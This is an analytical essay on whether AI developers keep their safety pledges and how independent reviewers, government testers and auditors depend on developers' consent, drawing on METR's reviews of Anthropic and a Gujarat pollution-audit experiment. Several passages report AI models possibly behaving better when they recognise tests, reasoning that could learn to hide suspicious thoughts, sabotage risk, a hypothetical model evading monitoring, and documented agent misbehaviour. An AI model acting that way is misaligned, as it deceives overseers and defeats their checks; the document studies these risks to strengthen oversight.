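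Google published a model card, its usual document on safety tests, 22 days after the release and added details of specific tests on 28 April, as TIME reported. It had defended the delay by calling the model "experimental", although it had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises and asking it to publish future reports on a set timetable. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

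Google admitted to TIME, however, that the institute had received the model only after its release. Calling the release "experimental" is a weak defence, because a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is public in the ordinary sense. But the pledges set no deadline, so the delay more clearly breaches their purpose than their wording. How thoroughly Google tested the model before 25 March matters more for safety, and the report's date doesn't show that.

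OpenAI had a similar delay with its Deep Research tool, publishing the safety report 22 days after the tool's launch in February 2025. It said it had tested the tool rigorously. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". This argument has some merit, because the White House pledge that OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful than any then available, and OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

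xAI's omission is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still published no safety report for it by the end of August. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called this "reckless", according to Fortune (2025).

### Shorter tests and disputed wording

Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release but only days for o3, a later OpenAI model, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly (2025) adds that the GPT-4 testers discovered concerning abilities only after two months, so a few days of testing might miss similar ones. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Shorter testing doesn't breach the White House pledge, which sets no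 minimum length. Later testers may also work faster by reusing earlier tests.

In other disputes, the company and its critics agree about what happened but disagree about what the promise means. Gallagher describes three from 2025 and 2026:

- **xAI.** Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.
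- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, which critics said required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.
- **Google.** It had promised new evaluations after any material increase in a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said its existing evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones.

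The case against xAI is the strongest, since both the limit and the score are public. Gallagher also points out that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on a user's behalf, so coding is an odd place to make an exception. OpenAI admits that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its own reading of the commitment, the duty depends on an ability it can't reliably detect. Google may well have kept its promise, because it had not necessarily agreed to publish the additional evaluations, but outsiders have only its word that it ran them.

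A dispute over OpenAI's newer framework also depends partly on what OpenAI did in private. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra included no tiers, though the Astra report does have long sections on alignment and on monitoring the model, which bear on loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It broke its promise if it had promised to publish the tiers, as the Midas Project maintains, but if it had promised only to assign them, it could have done so privately.

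### What outsiders can establish

Public evidence is most useful for checking whether and when a company published a document, and whether the document contains what the company promised. It can also reveal contradictions between published limits and published scores. It is much less useful for checking whether model weights are secure, tests were thorough, or managers ignored internal rules. These matters affect safety more directly, so the number of known breaches is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's conduct is.

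Judging companies by what they disclose also puts candid ones at a disadvantage. Anthropic came second in the White House scoring, and the public knows that it left out some elicitation techniques because Anthropic said so. A company that did not disclose similar lapses would appear to have a cleaner record.

Even clear compliance doesn't show that a promise changed anything. Companies would probably have advertised what their models can do even if they hadn't made a pledge to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

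Such reports would still depend on the company's own account unless someone else could examine the records and question the staff. According to *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), Anthropic has begun to allow something like this by giving six METR staff access close to that of its own risk teams, and it has no veto over what METR publishes.

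## Independent review and the developer's continuing consent

In an external review, outsiders assess a developer's safety claims or conduct. Some reviewers check the developer's argument that a model is safe. Others test the model themselves or investigate an accident. All of them need things that only the developer can provide, such as unpublished test results, staff who will answer questions, or a version of the model without its safeguards.

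Unless the law gives reviewers a right to those things, they rely on the developer's continuing consent, meaning its agreement at each stage of the work. The developer can withhold that agreement at seven points:

1. Starting the review. If no rule sets a date, nothing happens until the company wants it to.
2. Choosing the reviewer. The company can pick people who know the subject well, or people who are unlikely to cause trouble.
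3. Setting the scope. Reviewers who may look at only one kind of risk can miss a worse one.
4. Giving access. The company knows which documents, models and staff would reveal most, and the reviewers often don't.
5. Permitting publication. Reviewers who see secrets usually sign a nondisclosure agreement, which can let the company read their text first or even block it.
6. Acting on the findings. The company decides whether to fix what the reviewers criticise.
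7. Repeating the review. A company that disliked the first one may not want a second.

A company can bind itself on some of these points and not others, so a promise of "independent review" can constrain it a lot or very little.

### Anthropic's rules for review

Anthropic addresses all seven points in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its general aim is to "work toward" having outsiders comment publicly on its Risk Reports. It calls this an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

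A review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible reason. Anthropic changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Each change also moved the point at which outside review becomes mandatory. A model that helps people make biological weapons doesn't trigger a review unless it also crosses the research threshold.

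Karnofsky describes pressure to find that models had not crossed the older thresholds, which is a reason to worry about this one too. The pressure should be weaker now, though, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a model crosses the threshold.

Managers have less control over the redaction condition. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the redactions are significant, and employees who see the full report can complain if they think so. The condition makes some sense, because readers who can see the evidence can review it themselves.

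The LTBT can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. It gained this power on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log. The review may be private. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the LTBT did not use this power for the August report. He writes that if he were the LTBT, he would at minimum request a review next time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers and the LTBT approves them. The reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can give misleading results, and they can't be a team whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic may still pay the reviewers, which could affect how candid they are.

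The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep private to protect its legal rights. It "expects" to spend some time answering follow-up questions, which is weaker than promising to answer them. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They must keep confidential information private but can otherwise publish any criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

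Reviewers can't block a release. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the LTBT must also approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model, so customers may use a model for months before any reviewer comments on it. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later.

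Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late, but would not check whether the report's conclusions were right. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

### What METR's reviews found

METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's safety reports between October 2025 and May 2026. No rule required these reviews, and METR describes the process it used for the two in 2026 as a pilot.

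METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows the clearest benefit of close access. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions an AI takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions behind the argument. One was that training had not directly shaped the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, since that could teach a model to hide suspicious thoughts. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

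METR also saw the full text of the report and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, but it can't publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It got permission to question employees who had not seen those answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, in effect, had gone into newer models. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12, some of them new.

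The next review took three weeks, from 11 February 2026 until METR submitted its text for Anthropic's approval on 4 March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better because of it, and that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code, for misbehaviour by the model, instead of about 10%.

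That survey was also the main evidence in the next report METR reviewed, on the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. One question asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would give the same answer. Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

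METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic later told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published summary was wrong. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed staff hard to change their answers, though it received only summaries of the conversations. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

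METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported this conclusion and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science, despite months of public use. Without this evidence from outside the report, METR says, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer judging a model before its release would not have the evidence from public use.

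The review also reveals two weaknesses in version 3.4. METR took 52 days from its official start to produce a final text on one section of a Risk Report, but Anthropic now asks for comments on a whole report within 30 days. Version 3.4 allows the report to be divided among several reviewers, which would help. The redaction condition may also miss the problem that METR found, because a report can have few redactions and still withhold important evidence. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section, but the section relied on a survey that Anthropic summarised without publishing in full.

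Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It vetoed neither, and its checks led to only one change, when METR reworded a passage in the March review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR wants future checks to cover only confidential information. A general veto would not fit the terms of version 3.4, and Anthropic has no such veto under the newer arrangement with METR that Neely describes.

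All three reviews support Anthropic's main conclusion, and METR's independent testing gave METR some reason to do so. The reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond if a reviewer told it that the overall risk was unacceptable.

### Reviews of several companies and of incidents

A reviewer that comments on a company's report starts from the risks and evidence the company chose. METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR says it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. The report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, according to The Decoder.

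METR thinks the whole industry should have such assessments periodically. For now it only "tentatively" plans another for late 2026, and each company can decide whether to take part.

Investigations of accidents need even more cooperation, because the evidence is in the company's own logs. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents that followed. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

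The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. If METR finds a promising lead in the seventh week, it may need Anthropic's permission to follow it. Even so, most incidents get less outside investigation than this. METR has called on companies to log misbehaviour by their AI agents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation.

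### Testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024. In the run-up to an executive order of June 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

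The government's consent also matters. CAISI renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly forced out after four days. A government tester doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, but politicians can change its priorities or leadership.

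Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies to hand over their models. It received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, when it could do less about any danger it found. The institute does report unwelcome results, including an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has said it plans to assess how the model behaved.

The June order added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. It allows up to 30 days of access before a release but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller companies on 4 August.

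The White House has no plans to publish the terms of its framework for evaluating AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There may be good security reasons to hide how the government tests for hacking ability. But the White House is also keeping secret which models qualify, so when a company releases a model without government testing, outsiders can't tell whether the company ignored the framework or the model was never covered by it.

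Forlini also describes a case in which the developer's consent mattered much less. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. The government's power to do this did not come from the testing agreements. A company deciding whether to cooperate with government testers has to consider what else the government could do, so its consent may be less free than the word "voluntary" suggests.

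### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" that day, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

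The companies made four commitments, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*:

- to put controls in place that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to keep them from hacking or misusing computer systems;
- to have outsiders assess them;
- to have an independent committee of the board review progress reports on the controls.

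The White House announced no means of enforcing any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord relies on outside assessors, but he told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for someone to come in and examine them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

Opinions of the accord differ mostly over whether self-regulation can work at all. Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the accord is in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard but leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

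The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines and lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

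The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve, have the auditor start in the summer, and still meet its own deadline. The auditors also arrive a month before the standards are due, so they may at first have little to audit against.

On the seven points, the signatories have given up deciding whether and when to hire an auditor. They still choose the auditor, and no published deadline covers giving access, publishing the findings, correcting faults or holding a second audit.

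### After a damning report

Suppose a reviewer publishes findings that a developer's newest model can evade the company's monitoring, and that managers knew this and released the model anyway. The press coverage is terrible, and the managers don't want a repeat. The table shows whether they could prevent the next review under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can the developer prevent the next review? |
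|---|---|
| Compulsory review under Anthropic's version 3.4 | Not while both conditions hold and the text stays the same, but it can propose a different reviewer |
| Review that the LTBT requests under version 3.4 | No, though the findings may stay private |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Yes, by not inviting METR back |
| METR's assessment of four companies | Yes, for its own part, though METR could still assess the others |
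| METR's incident investigation | Yes, by refusing to extend it or to agree to another |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Probably, by withholding its next model, but the US government could respond with other powers |
| US pre-release framework | Apparently, since it is voluntary, but the terms are secret |
| White House accord | Probably, since no published deadline requires a second audit |

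Anthropic's own rules give the most protection. If it tried to replace a harsh reviewer with a lenient one, the LTBT could reject the replacement, and Anthropic would have to keep proposing others until the LTBT accepted one. Anthropic could avoid a compulsory review by redacting less, but the public would then see more of the evidence, which is an acceptable result. It could also avoid one by concluding that its new model had not crossed the research threshold, and outsiders would find that conclusion much harder to dispute.

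If that failed, the board could rewrite the policy without the LTBT's approval, though the LTBT could eventually elect different directors. The protection therefore depends on how willing the LTBT is to oppose the company's managers. The LTBT has not yet requested a review of even an ordinary Risk Report.

Under the accord, the managers could end the auditor's contract without breaking their promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December. If they then hired a friendlier auditor, they would still appear to be complying.

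### Whether refusal would be worth it

A developer that can refuse a review may still accept one, because refusing straight after a damning report would suggest that it wanted to avoid more criticism. METR's terms made this kind of embarrassment more likely, because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout both reviews in 2026, that they were under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have known that METR had reviewed the report and that its findings were being withheld.

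But people notice a missing review only if they were expecting one. Nobody had promised an outside review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so Mowshowitz complained only mildly about the lack of one. Under the secret US framework, outsiders might never learn of a refusal. A company can also withdraw its cooperation less conspicuously. It can answer fewer questions, narrow the review's scope, or say it has found a reviewer with more relevant expertise, and any of these might have an innocent explanation.

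Willing companies may also give deeper access than a law would require. METR shared a Slack channel with Anthropic's staff and could ask about anything it didn't understand. An inspector with a legal right to certain documents might receive only those documents, and only after the company's lawyers had read them. The discovery about the model's written reasoning came from a follow-up question that nobody could have written into a statute in advance, and Anthropic had to do new work to answer it.

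This is a good reason to keep voluntary reviews, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. A legal right to some minimum of access would not stop a company from offering more, although it might make some companies more guarded. METR has so far had access only to companies that agreed to take part, so we can infer little about how much a reluctant one would allow. If METR goes ahead with its second assessment in late 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI will have to decide whether to open their records again to a reviewer that found dozens of incidents the first time.

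## Whether a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer can be candid

Reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient with the company, even if they own none of its shares. Their independence also depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss them, who sees their draft, and what else they sell to the company.

A company can give up some of these controls and keep the rest. Anthropic, for example, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) reject its choice of reviewer but may still pay the reviewer, while companies under the White House accord hire their own auditors.

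Setting the fee in advance stops a company from paying more for a better verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, recommends that payment never depend on the result. It adds that this isn't enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings.

A company that sees a draft can correct mistakes and point auditors to evidence they missed, but it can also try to persuade them to drop a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose taking comments only at set points and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see the company's objections and how the auditors responded.

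A reviewer that also sells the developer other services may be less candid, because it could lose a more valuable contract by writing a harsh review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives consulting and model evaluations as examples of such services, and suggests choosing a reviewer that sells the developer neither.

Strict independence rules also shrink a small pool of experts, many of whom hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep such shares if they disclose them. People who recently worked for AI companies could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead.

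### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether dependence changes what reviewers report comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers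 estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
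3. Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

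Late in the experiment, the technicians also visited some of the factories under the old rules. The auditors of these factories didn't know this might happen. For airborne particles, they had reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, but the technicians found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made a factory look compliant without attracting attention. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because making up a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

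| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to technicians | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under the old and new rules at once, and those same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

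The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an accurate audit, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for those far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

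The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues expect each change to work poorly alone. If factories still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if the fees came from a pool, and without backchecks an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

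### What carries over to AI

Firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful when the factory neither chose nor paid them and someone might check their work, though their expertise and reputation were the same in both groups of factories. This is the finding most relevant to AI, and nothing about it is specific to pollution.

The backchecks are much harder to copy in AI safety review. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If a second reviewer thinks the risk is ten times higher, that doesn't show that the first was dishonest. Reviewers couldn't be paid a bonus for accuracy either, because there is no measured value to check their estimates against, and a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer would reward guessing what that reviewer will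 say.

However, some parts of an AI review can be checked this way. A second team could repeat a sample of the company's tests, or confirm that the model on sale is the one the first team examined. This would make it harder for a lenient reviewer to overlook wrong results, though the reviewer could still misjudge what the results mean.

The experiment also had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist organisations that assess frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models. Random assignment among so few organisations would often send the same one back to the same company. Reviewers also need time to learn how a company works, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer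 than a year.

Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a factory, but its weaker penalties for moderate violations seem to have produced little improvement. That is a bad sign for AI reviews that carry no penalty at all. Although audits were legally required, around three in ten factories submitted none in a given year, and the researchers found signs that the most polluting factories were among them. Developers with the most to hide may likewise be the least willing to volunteer for a review.

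### From dependence to leniency

The argument that dependent reviewers will be lenient has four premises: reviewers want to work with the company again, the company decides whether they do, it prefers reviewers who find less fault, and reviewers can soften their findings without anyone noticing. If all four are true, reviewers have a reason to be lenient and little reason not to be.

In most AI reviews today, the company decides who reviews it, and reviewers have good reason to want to be chosen again. Even those who don't need the fee need access to the models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. For an organisation that exists to study dangerous AI, losing access to the newest models may be worse than losing a fee.

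It is less clear that companies prefer lenient reviewers. Anthropic invited METR back after a first review that listed a dozen problems. A Gujarat factory needed only a report that would satisfy the regulator, but an AI company may also want to persuade customers, governments and its own staff, who would give little weight to praise from a reviewer known to be lenient. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, and a company would find it harder to tolerate a verdict that its model is too dangerous than criticism of its evidence.

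Softening a finding is easier in AI reviews than in pollution audits. An auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, but someone reviewing an AI company can ask one fewer follow-up question, or call a risk "low" when "moderate" would be just as defensible. The reviewer may not do this deliberately. Duflo and colleagues cite work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

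Dependence on the developer gives reviewers a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't show that any particular review was lenient. METR called the evidence in one of Anthropic's reports inadequate, which is hard to explain if dependence always made reviewers lenient. A dependent reviewer's praise deserves more scepticism than its criticism, because a reviewer who criticises the developer risks not being invited back.

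### Free reviews, many clients and a good name

Philanthropic donors pay for part of today's AI assessment, and a reviewer that takes no fee has no income to lose from the company. But it still needs the company to grant it access and invite it back, which may matter more to a specialist nonprofit than the fee.

A reviewer with many clients can risk losing one by being candid. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. The frontier AI industry has too few companies for auditors to meet that standard easily. If a firm reviewed only the six companies that signed the White House accord, and earned the same from each, it would get almost 17% of its income from each one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also have clients outside the industry.

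The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have many customers besides the developer. Homewood and colleagues rate both these firms and AI specialists such as METR highly for reputation. They rate the accounting firms highly for experience with compliance reviews but low for knowledge of frontier AI, and the specialists the reverse. A team that combined the two would know more, but each partner would bring its own ties to the developer.

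Reputation gives even a dependent reviewer a reason to be candid, because a reviewer caught being lenient could lose the trust that makes its approval valuable. Homewood and colleagues point out that companies typically look for reputable auditors. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but false reports were still common there.

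Reputation can keep a reviewer candid only if people also discover the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer says that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe when the true chance is one in fifty. The catastrophe probably won't happen in either case, so the lenient reviewer will look right. Reputation therefore protects better against errors that others can check, such as a misreported test score, than against mistaken judgements about rare disasters.

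### What the proposed remedies would change

The table shows which of the seven points of consent each main proposal would take away from the developer. Several proposals would do little unless combined with others.

| Proposal | What the developer could no longer decide | What it could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers | Who the reviewer is | Whether to have a review |
| Pooled fees | None of the seven, though it could no longer cut off a critic's fee | Who the reviewer is, unless someone else assigns one |
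| Audit at the third assurance level | Scope and access, for several years | Whether to accept an audit at that level |
| Comprehensive compliance review | When to repeat it, whether to publish a summary, and whether to delay some work after a bad result | Who the reviewer is |
| Standards body with legal backing | Potentially all seven, depending on its powers | Depends on the law |
| Standards body without legal backing | Whatever its members agree to give up | Whether to remain a member |

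Brundage and colleagues list four possible sources of money for the pool: insurers, regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This incentive to judge risks accurately is weaker for the worst disasters, because an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, while the damage may far exceed it.

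Their four assurance levels rank audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and mostly accept what the company tells them. They place METR's first review of Anthropic at this level. At level 2, auditors work for months, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. Level 3 audits last for years, and auditors can examine anything they consider relevant. Level 4 audits are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditors. The estimated cost rises from $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

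The grades would stop a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that the whole company is safe, but they would still let it pay for its own audits below level 3. From level 3 up, Brundage and colleagues require the money to come from someone other than the company. They thought in January 2026 that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

The same proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the US created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is the closest substitute for the Gujarat backchecks, because auditors would have to worry about the inspector's opinion of their work as well as the client's.

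Compliance reviewers have a narrower task, which is to check whether a company has followed its own framework. Because any two reviewers would check against the same text, a second review could expose a careless or lenient first one. The least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe is a one-off review by a Big Four firm, based on material such as organisation charts, after which the company announces only that the review took place. In the most demanding version, reviewers return every 12 months and examine technical evidence, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

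Vague promises limit even the demanding version of review, because a reviewer cannot find a company in breach of a clause that says it "may" consult experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the promises that are too unclear to check. Their middle option has its own conflict of interest because it pairs a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm, the kind of business most likely to be selling model evaluations to the same developer.

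Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports two other proposals that would change the reviewer's relationship to the developer. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access like that of employees, and OpenAI backs a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to embed such evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Embedded evaluators would see far more, but they would also work alongside the people they are judging. Rivals don't depend on the developer's goodwill for income, but they could gain from a harsh verdict, or go easy in the hope that the other company will do the same for them.

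### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The model was FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a broker that dislikes an inspection can't leave and carry on trading. A faithful copy of FINRA would therefore remove much of a developer's power to refuse or replace its reviewer.

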